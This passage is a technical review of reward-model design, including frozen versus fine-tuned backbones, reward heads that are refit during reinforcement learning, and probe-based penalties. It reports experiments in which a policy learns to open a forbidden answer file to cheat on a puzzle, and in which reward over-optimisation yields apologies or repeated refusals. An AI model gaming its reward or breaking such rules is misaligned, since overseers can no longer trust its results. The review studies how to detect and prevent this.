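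The same experiment included edits that kept the caption true. The 2B head scored the original above the edited caption 51.2% of the time, close to chance, so it wasn't simply detecting edits. The untrained likelihood score was higher for the original 91% of the time.

### Retraining on the policy's own errors

Best-of-N compares answers from a single policy, so Li and colleagues trained a new 2B head on such comparisons. They collected the policy's sampled answers to each prompt, marked them right or wrong with a lightweight automatic check, and paired right answers with wrong ones. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% from question answering and the rest from captions.

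The table gives the share of captions that mention an object absent from the photograph, so lower is better. The two prompt sets contain different photographs from COCO, an image collection with object labels. The last column shows the result of always choosing the best of the 16 candidates.

| Prompt set and policy | Greedy | 8B head, caption edits | 2B head, policy's errors | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
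| First set, 2B policy | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B policy | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B policy | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B policy | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The retrained head reduced the rate by 5.1 points on average relative to greedy decoding. A version trained without pairs from the second set still reduced the rate on that set by 4.1 points. Both reductions are less than half of the possible improvement. CHAIR also supplied the caption labels for training, and it counts only objects on COCO's list. A head could lower the rate by selecting vaguer captions, and the study did not separately measure how informative the selected captions are.

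The same head was less accurate at judging other models' responses on VL-RewardBench, scoring 61.5% compared with 67.9% for the 2B head trained on caption edits. Most of its training pairs differ in whether the answer to a question is correct, so they cover few of the descriptive errors that dominate that benchmark. On MMRB2's reasoning pairs, it scored slightly higher than the caption-edit head, at 53.9% compared with 53.3%.

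Starting from the caption-edit head may avoid the drop. With the 4B backbone and 2,400 pairs of the policy's answers, a head trained from fresh weights scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench, while one that started from the caption-edit head scored 69.0%, a point more than the caption-edit head itself. The training problem is convex, so both heads would have reached the same endpoint with enough training, and their scores differ because training stopped earlier. Li and colleagues don't report whether the 4B head that kept its benchmark score also selects better captions.

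The method also worked for image generation. An image model drew 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked them for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. A random picture passed 76.5% of the time. Selecting pictures with the 2B head trained on caption edits lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points, while selecting with an 8B head trained on 3,000 pairs of checked pictures raised it by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Selecting with CLIP, which had no training for the task, raised it by 3.0 points.

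Better selection has not yet led to better training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B policy with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4% when the automatic check ordered the pairs, and to 41.2% when the order was random. It fell to 39.0% when the 8B caption-edit head ordered them, but the captions also became 7% shorter, which leaves less room to mention an absent object.

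## The same reward model trained with the backbone frozen and unfrozen

When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the backbone instead of freezing it, their reward model scored 11 points higher on ordinary preference data but 10 points lower on edited captions. Five other studies also compare frozen and trainable backbones using the same model and data. Some of them train the backbone with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and the other settings don't always match, so the design of each comparison matters as much as its result.

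### Three sizes of training set

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models built on the chat model Gemma-2B with a frozen backbone, a trained backbone, and a trained backbone with a penalty that protects the hidden states. The third method is called GRM (generalizable reward model). The training sets contained 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data.

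The table shows pairwise accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two tests with different prompts and responses. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human choices between chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
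| 8,000 | Trained, GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Trained, GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Trained, GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone raised accuracy on familiar data by 3.9 points and lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the loss to feature distortion and say that with enough data the model with a trained backbone overtakes the frozen one, as it does here by 40,000 pairs. Fifty times as many pairs raised the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the trained model.

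The evidence for freezing is weak even at 8,000 pairs. The two models tied on MT-Bench, and HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so each score on it has a sampling error of about 3 points.

The comparison may also be unfair to the frozen model. Yang, Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every model in their main experiments, which suits LoRA on the backbone better than a head trained alone. The optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Two passes over 8,000 pairs in batches of 16 take 1,000 steps, so no weight in the head could move by much more than 0.01. The run with 400,000 pairs had fifty times as many steps and scored about the same, which suggests that the frozen features were the main limit. The researchers could have settled whether the learning rate held the frozen model back by fitting a linear head to convergence on stored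 hidden states.

The paper's main text describes the frozen model's head as nonlinear, but its appendix describes it as linear, so it is unclear which was used. The trained backbones in the main experiments used rank-32 LoRA, so these results don't show what full fine-tuning would have done.

### How GRM protects the hidden states

GRM keeps the language model's word-prediction layer and adds the reward head beside it, so both use the same hidden states. The training loss is

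loss = (1 − α) · (Bradley-Terry loss) + α · (text loss)

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y | x))

Here y is the better response to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability that the word-prediction layer gives y. By default α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The log-probability of a whole response is a large negative number, so the text loss is almost exactly −β log π(y | x). If log π is −100, the text loss is 10.00. GRM therefore adds a small amount of ordinary language-model training on the better responses. The text loss rises if a change to the hidden states improves the reward but makes those responses harder to predict.

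Yang, Ding and colleagues motivate this loss by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. They add to the reward model's loss the highest value that any policy could reach on average reward minus β times its drift from the original policy π₀. The policy that reaches this value is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The value it reaches on prompt x is β log Z(x), and rearranging the formula gives

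β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This equation holds for every response, including the better one in each training pair. If the average reward of those better responses is fixed at zero, then lowering the value means raising π*(y | x) for them, as language-model training does. The last step replaces π* with the output of the word-prediction layer, which shares hidden states with the reward but doesn't satisfy the equation. The derivation therefore makes the loss a sensible choice but doesn't prove that the loss stops a policy from exploiting the reward model.

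The experiments give better support. Performance on the shifted tests was worse with α at 0 or 0.1 than with values in between. The researchers also computed the text loss on web pages, books and scientific papers instead of the better responses. With 40,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 74.5%, half the gain from GRM's usual text. Keeping the hidden states useful for predicting general text therefore accounts for part of the benefit, and the rest seems to come from using text that resembles the preference data.

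With 8,000 pairs, GRM did better on all three tests than ordinary training with 40,000. A developer with little data can therefore use GRM instead of freezing the backbone, though GRM still requires a backward pass through it. Training the two-billion-weight model on 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU hours.

### An image generator as the backbone

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a reward model for generated images from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generator learned to turn noise into images that match a prompt, and never learned to judge them. The reward model works as follows:

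1. Compress the image into the generator's internal format and mix in 0.5% noise, because the generator learned from noisy inputs.
2. Run the image and the prompt through the generator's transformer once.
3. Average the hidden states over the image positions at four of the 38 layers, which gives 9,728 numbers.
4. Feed these to a multilayer head that outputs the score.

The researchers trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the frozen version, they trained only a head of about 10 million weights. The table includes a smaller generator and, for comparison, CLIP's score for how well the image matches the prompt.

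| Backbone | Part trained on preferences | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | None | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| Generator, 2.5 billion weights | Backbone and head | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Generator, 8.1 billion weights | Head only | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| Generator, 8.1 billion weights | Backbone and head | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

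Training the backbone raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points. Freezing the large generator lowered accuracy about as much as replacing it with an unfrozen one less than a third of its size. On ImageReward and PickScore, the frozen version was hardly better than CLIP, which had no preference training.

A different choice of layers would probably not close the gap between the frozen and trained backbones. When Yang, Ma and colleagues trained heads on single layers of the frozen generator, accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% about two-thirds of the way up, then declined. Combining two groups of layers raised accuracy to 72.7%, 5 points below the trained backbone.

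The training data included samples from the same sources as all four tests, so the comparison shows how much freezing the backbone hurts performance on familiar kinds of data but gives little evidence about distribution shift.

### LoRA improves chat and harms reasoning

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared head-only training with LoRA while testing a method for generating training data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, to find relevant features that the existing examples never activate. A language model then writes examples that activate them.

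The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on their own data and on data from other generation methods, with about 300 synthetic examples from each. Seven of these datasets have both head-only and rank-16 LoRA results. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after training on the researchers' own data, and the average over all seven datasets.

| RewardBench category | Own data, head only | Own data, LoRA | Seven datasets, head only | Seven datasets, LoRA |
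|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 82.7% | 94.4% | 76.4% | 87.5% |
| Chat Hard | 69.6% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Safety | 74.3% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning | 72.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 64.2% |
| Average | 74.8% | 76.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% |

The overall averages differ by only half a point, but LoRA raised accuracy on Chat by 7 to 15 points and lowered accuracy on Reasoning by up to 12 points. Both effects appeared with all seven datasets. Li, Wu and colleagues describe LoRA as consistently better across the categories, but it was consistently better only on Chat.

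The preference data came from conversations rated for helpfulness, which are much more like the Chat category than the mathematics and code in Reasoning. The LoRA model may have learned what people like in a conversational answer and then applied it to solutions where correctness matters more. A head on frozen features is less able to learn such a preference.

The training runs also differed in length and batch size, with the head-only models going through the data five times in batches of 4 and the LoRA models once in batches of 8. These differences alone seem unlikely to help Chat and harm Reasoning so consistently, but they could affect the size of both changes.

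The same study trained classifiers to detect toxic requests. LoRA beat head-only training with all seven datasets, by 4 to 16 points on a measure that combines finding toxic requests with avoiding false alarms. The classifiers had only about 200 toxic training examples, and the test requests came from a different source. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

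### Better heads on frozen features

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, tested whether a better head can make up for a frozen backbone, as it partly did in Ying and colleagues' work on brain activity. The *IntelliAsk* reward model scores questions a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper. Experts labeled 572 questions yes or no on three criteria: whether the question takes effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper, and concerns the paper's actual content.

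The reward model pools gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for the last 50 output tokens into one vector of 2,880 numbers, and a separate head predicts each label from that vector. The researchers compared a standard multilayer head with a small transformer that cuts the vector into segments and processes them as a sequence.

With the backbone frozen, the multilayer head averaged 65% accuracy and the transformer head 72%. Unfreezing the backbone raised these to 67% and 73%. Switching to the transformer head therefore helped much more than unfreezing the backbone. The gain of one or two points from unfreezing may be noise, because there were so few annotated questions. Sharma and colleagues kept the frozen version, which trained in under 30 minutes on one GPU.

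Both heads start from the same pooled vector, so the transformer head had no extra information. The multilayer head must have failed to use information already in the vector, perhaps because its size or training settings were unsuitable. A similar failure in other studies would make freezing look worse than it is.

In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) controlled for the number of trained weights. Their model scores how similar two images are, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense. They asked a large vision-language model to judge the similarity of dog photographs by breed, colour and lighting, pose, coat texture, or background. They then trained CLIP to reproduce the judgments, using 1,000 photographs of 25 breeds.

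They compared a linear head on frozen CLIP features, a multilayer head, and LoRA inside CLIP. The multilayer head had as many weights as the LoRA matrices in CLIP's image network. The first row of the table gives the rank correlation with the judge's scores on new photographs of the same 25 breeds, averaged over the five criteria. The other rows show how much training on breed similarity improved CLIP's score, out of 100, for retrieving images of the same category.

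| Measure | Linear head | Multilayer head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge, familiar breeds | 0.621 | 0.759 | 0.816 |
| Gain in retrieval, new breeds | +13.9 | +22.8 | +38.1 |
| Gain in retrieval, textures, flowers, cars and pets | +5.5 | +8.2 | +14.7 |

The multilayer head closed 71% of the gap between the linear head and LoRA on familiar breeds, but only 37% on new breeds. Extra capacity in the head therefore substituted fairly well for changing the backbone when the test resembled the training data, but poorly when it didn't.

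All three methods included a penalty, much like GRM's text loss, for moving CLIP's image-caption predictions away from those of the original model. Without the penalty, LoRA agreed with the judge equally well, but its accuracy on 12 standard classification tests fell from 62.3% to 56.7%, compared with 61.8% for the original CLIP. The large gain on new breeds thus comes from an unfrozen backbone trained with the penalty, and LoRA without it could damage abilities that the similarity test doesn't measure.

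### Freezing part of the backbone

Developers can also freeze only the layers they most want to preserve. Meta's Llama team did this for a reward model that judges answers about images (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They connected a reward model already trained on text preferences to an image encoder through added attention layers. They trained the encoder and the added layers but kept the original language layers frozen.

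The team reports that freezing the language part generally improved accuracy, especially when a judgment depended on knowledge or writing quality, but gives no figures for this comparison. The hidden states still change because the added layers feed into the frozen ones, so this design is closer to training adapters than to training a head alone.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained *ImageReward*, a reward model for generated images, on about 137,000 comparisons. Their backbone was BLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The model overfitted quickly, and freezing some of the transformer layers helped. The best setting in their search froze 70% of the layers, but they also tuned the learning rate and batch size, and the best number of frozen layers may depend on both.

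### Testing the explanations

The table arranges the comparisons by the amount of training data and by how closely the test resembles that data. Positive numbers mean that training the backbone helped. All numbers are percentage points except those in the row for familiar dog breeds.

| Study | Training data | Test | Gain over frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Ding and colleagues | 8,000 pairs | Similar | +3.9 |
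| Yang, Ding and colleagues | 8,000 pairs | Shifted | −3.7 and +0.1 |
| Yang, Ding and colleagues | 400,000 pairs | Similar | +8.3 |
| Yang, Ding and colleagues | 400,000 pairs | Shifted | +7.0 and +1.7 |
| Yang, Ma and colleagues | Several image preference datasets | Similar | +5.3 to +9.5 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues, rewards | About 300 synthetic examples | Chat | +11.1 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues, rewards | About 300 synthetic examples | Reasoning | −6.5 |
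| Li, Wu and colleagues, toxicity | About 200 toxic examples | Shifted | +4 to +16 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 572 labelled questions | Similar | +1 to +2 |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues, multilayer head | 1,000 photographs | Familiar breeds | +0.06 in correlation |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues, multilayer head | 1,000 photographs | New breeds | +15.3 |

The amount of data clearly matters within one experiment. Yang, Ding and colleagues found that training the backbone helped more as the number of pairs grew, on all three tests. Across studies, however, the number of labels does little to predict whether freezing helps. LoRA beat the frozen backbone with about 200 toxic examples, while ImageReward still benefited from partial freezing with 137,000 comparisons. Label quality probably also matters, since Sun and colleagues found that small models on frozen embeddings held up best when labels were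 few or very noisy.

The size of the shift doesn't predict the result by itself either. Training the backbone on chat data lowered Reasoning scores, but in the dog breed case it helped more on new breeds than on familiar ones. One possible reason is that new breeds require the same judgment as familiar ones. The features that separate two terriers also help separate two spaniels, so improving them for familiar breeds helps with new ones too. Mathematics and code require a different judgment from chat, and features that predict a pleasant conversational answer may lead to wrong scores there. If this is right, a developer should ask whether the standard of quality will change in use, as well as whether the text or images will look different.

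In some studies, freezing the backbone hurts performance partly because the head is weak. A weak head accounts for most of the gap between the linear head and LoRA on familiar dog breeds, and replacing the head in *IntelliAsk* improved results more than training the backbone did. But the frozen image generator performed much worse than the unfrozen one even with a head of 10 million weights, so a larger head can't always make up for information missing from the features. Poor tuning may also contribute. Yang, Ding and colleagues; Li, Wu and colleagues; and Ghiasvand and colleagues each used the same learning rate for the frozen and trained versions of their reward or similarity models, although the best rates for a head and for LoRA can differ greatly.

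The effect of freezing may depend mostly on what the backbone learned beforehand, but these studies give only indirect evidence for this. The image generator had no training in judging images and gained 5 to 10 points when its backbone was trained. Llama 3's language layers had already learned to score text, and freezing them improved accuracy. This fits the *RewardUQ* results on preference-tuned backbones. But the two models also differ in data, task and size. A cleaner test would train a chat model and a reward model made from it on the same new preference pairs, each once with the backbone frozen and once with it trainable.

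## Reward heads in use while the policy is being trained

The comparisons between frozen and trainable backbones used fixed test sets. During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers drift away from those the head was trained on, and the head may rank them badly even if it ranked the early answers well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training reinforced the apologies until the run collapsed.

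### How optimisation outruns a fixed head

Suppose each answer has two features, its quality q and its amount of apology a. Across the initial policy's answers, they are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is q + a − a²/4, so people like a little more apology but find a lot annoying. On the initial answers, the best linear fit to this reward is q + a, up to a constant.

With a drift penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), as in the derivation of GRM's loss. With this head, each feature's average rises from 0 to 1/β. The head's score then rises by 2/β, but the true reward rises by only 2/β − 1/(4β²).

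A developer could instead keep refitting the head on the policy's current answers, with correct labels. When the average of a is m, a new linear fit weights apologies by 1 − m/2. This weight reaches zero at m = 2, where more apology stops helping. If refitting keeps pace with training, m settles at 1/(β + 0.5), which is always below 2.

| β | Gain in the fixed head's score | True gain with the fixed head | True gain with refitting |
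|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 4.00 | 4.89 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 0 | 8.96 |

The fixed head does slightly better with light optimisation, because its larger weight on apologies moves the policy further in a direction that still helps. With strong optimisation, the score it gives keeps rising, but the policy loses all of its true gain.

Refitting a linear head takes little computation, since scoring the new answers already produces their hidden states. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) refits a linear readout throughout reinforcement learning, but uses it to predict the expected reward, not to supply the reward. The readout's predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.834, and none of seven deeper networks exceeded 0.814.

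Correct labels are harder to get. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updates its reward model on the policy's current answers, labelled by whether the final result is correct. At each iteration, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates a reward model on one set of current samples, then uses it to score the rest. Li and colleagues also relied on checked answers to retrain their head on the policy's errors.

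### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model at every training step without any new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states:

1. While the policy writes an answer, R2M keeps its last-layer hidden state for every token.
2. The reward model's frozen backbone processes the same text and produces its usual last-token state H.
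3. An attention module compares H with each of the policy's states and combines those states into a new vector Ĥ, which has the same length as H.
4. A linear head scores the mixture ωH + (1 − ω)Ĥ.

The weight ω on the reward model's own state starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7 about 40% of the way through training, so that state always makes up more than half of the mixture.

R2M trains only the attention module and the head. Huang and colleagues argue that updating the whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. They also expect the backbone's features to generalise, because it learned them from a huge amount of text, whereas the head learned only from preference data. They cite the last-layer retraining results of Kirichenko and colleagues in support. But with Llama 8B models as both policy and reward model, the attention module has about 34 million weights,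 compared with about 4,000 for a linear head.

After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It then minimises

loss = 0.7 · (Bradley-Terry loss) + 0.3 · (−Σ p_j log p_j)

where the p_j come from a softmax over the standardised scores of all the answers to that prompt. Huang and colleagues add the second term because the scores within a group become nearly equal late in training, and they describe it as enlarging the gaps. Standardising divides by the spread of the scores, however, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves this term unchanged. It can only change the pattern of the scores, for example by making one answer stand out from the rest.

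The labels are the reward model's own judgments, so they can't directly correct its mistakes. In the example above, a head that scores q + a would label pairs by q + a, and refitting it on those labels would leave its direction unchanged.

One version in the experiments updates only the original head on its own scores. The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The dialogue columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and the last column gives win rates against reference summaries.

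| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled pairs | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the head updated | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

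R2M beat the fixed reward model by 2.9 to 6.3 points. Updating only the head helped a little in dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by 8 points. The results followed the same pattern with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a similar algorithm that also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 labelled test pairs to 77% to 79%, compared with 72% for the fixed reward model. The training labels contained no outside information, so the policy's hidden states probably supplied useful information. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the Llama win rate to 25.4%, lower than with the fixed reward model.

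It is less clear that the states need to be up to date. A second language model's features might help even if they never changed, and Huang and colleagues did not test R2M with states from a frozen copy of the policy. Their theorem doesn't settle this either, because the smaller upper bound it gives R2M on reward error doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the term for the policy's drift is the same in both bounds.

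According to Huang and colleagues, this adds little computation because the policy computes its hidden states anyway. Storing the states for a 512-token text takes about 4 MB with the Llama policy at two bytes per number, so the 512 answers in one training step need about 2 GB. If the two models run on different machines, putting a copy of the attention module on the policy's machine would avoid sending these states over the network.

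SAVE, a related method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), updates the backbone as well as the head. It labels an answer good or bad by comparing the answer's score with the average score the reward model predicts for that prompt. Average accuracy on six reward benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. These labels also come from the reward model, so the gains may depend on the model being mostly right at the start.

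### The policy's own states or a frozen copy

A head can also compute the reward from the policy's own hidden states, without a separate reward model. But training the policy on that reward can shift those states, which may change the score without improving the answers. If a frozen copy of the model processes the policy's text instead, the score can change only if the text changes.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared the two arrangements on a number puzzle. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact value was in a file that the policy was told not to open. The task reward depended only on solving the puzzle in few attempts, so the policy could get a higher reward by opening the file.

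The researchers subtracted a penalty based on a linear readout of hidden states associated with cheating. After training the policies on the number puzzle, they also tested them on chess problems with a similar forbidden file. An honest solution is one reached without opening the file.

| Training reward | Puzzle: opened the file | Puzzle: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
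|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 0.15 | not reported | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Task reward alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With penalty from the policy's own states | almost 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| With penalty from a frozen model | almost 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the frozen model gave the most honest chess solutions. This advantage may come from better features rather than from freezing, because the paper describes the frozen model in this experiment as Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the policy.

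A second experiment by Fel and colleagues based the reward on a linear direction separating harmful from safe answers. One version used the states of a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and the other used the policy's own states and refitted the direction after every update. With Mistral-7B, both versions cut the harmfulness score on the main test from 0.70 to 0.01, and both policies still answered 80% of safe prompts. With a Llama-3 model, the policy trained with the frozen copy answered 86% of safe prompts and the other answered 80%. Each setting had only one run, so this better-matched comparison shows at most a small advantage for the frozen copy.

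Freezing the reward model doesn't prevent the policy from over-optimising its text. After longer training with the frozen copy, the policy wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. A developer therefore still has to read the answers or score them independently.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also read rewards from a frozen copy. They trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims, and small attention-based heads scored each attempt. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The trained policy made 10% fewer false claims even without the heads at test time. It still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims overall.

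Prasad and colleagues then used the reward heads to choose among 32 attempts, giving the heads either the frozen copy's states or the trained policy's. In the one run they tested, the success rates were almost identical, so the frozen copy was unnecessary after training, at least in that case.

A frozen copy of π₀ may add little computation during training, because the usual drift penalty already requires running π₀ on every answer, and a reward head could read the hidden states from that same pass.

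### A fixed head that held up

Some fixed heads work well throughout training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-1.7B using 500 science answers, which GPT-4o labeled for about $2.43. The head predicts whether an answer meets one written criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these predictions over the question's criteria.

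The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without refitting the head. The policy's score, graded separately by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with rewards from an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts produced a policy that scored 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. GPT-4o also supplied the head's labels, so its grades aren't fully independent, but human judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 72 of 100 comparisons.

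Explicit criteria may have made this reward harder to exploit than a general preference score. The backbone receives each criterion along with the answer, so the head doesn't have to encode everything that makes an answer good.

Larger backbones gave more accurate heads but not better policies. The accuracy column is an F1 score on fixed answers, averaged over met and unmet criteria.

| Frozen backbone | Head's accuracy | Trained policy's score |
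|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger heads gave many of the policy's answers rewards close to the maximum. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it has little to learn from when the rewards are nearly equal. A test on fixed answers can miss this problem because those answers vary more in quality.

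### What a weak reward can test

*OR Else* used a reward model with a frozen 1B backbone and a million-weight head in all 12 of its reinforcement learning runs. The reward model ranked only 60 to 61% of its 8,000 training pairs correctly. The runs compared two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with modified versions that smooth the rule for stopping an update once a token's probability has moved far enough.

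With GRPO and two answers per prompt, each update favours the higher-scoring answer. If the reward model picks the better answer 60% of the time, 40% of the updates favour the worse one. As with errors in preference labels, random mistakes partly cancel over many updates, but the policy learns from consistent ones, such as scoring longer answers too highly. Accuracy could also fall below 60% on the policy's own answers, since two samples from one policy are often very similar.

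Such a reward can still test whether an algorithm raises the score it optimises. All the runs used the same reward model, so differences between reward models can't explain the results. Over three runs each, the modified PPO ended with an average score of 0.500 and ordinary PPO with 0.195. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.305 means the higher-scoring answer should win about 58% of the time. That figure assumes the reward model's probabilities are accurate for the new answers.

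The scores can't show whether people would prefer the answers, as the paper acknowledges. Using the same reward model for every policy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because its errors may favour some policies more than others. The policy changed much more within each round of updates in the GRPO runs than in the PPO runs. The average change in a token's log-probability was mostly between 5 and 13 for GRPO, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for PPO. A change of 5 multiplies or divides a probability by about 150. Policies that change this much have more opportunity to reach answers that the reward model scores wrongly, so GRPO's score of 0.488 might reflect better answers or more reward-model errors in its favour. Human comparisons of the final answers could distinguish the two explanations.
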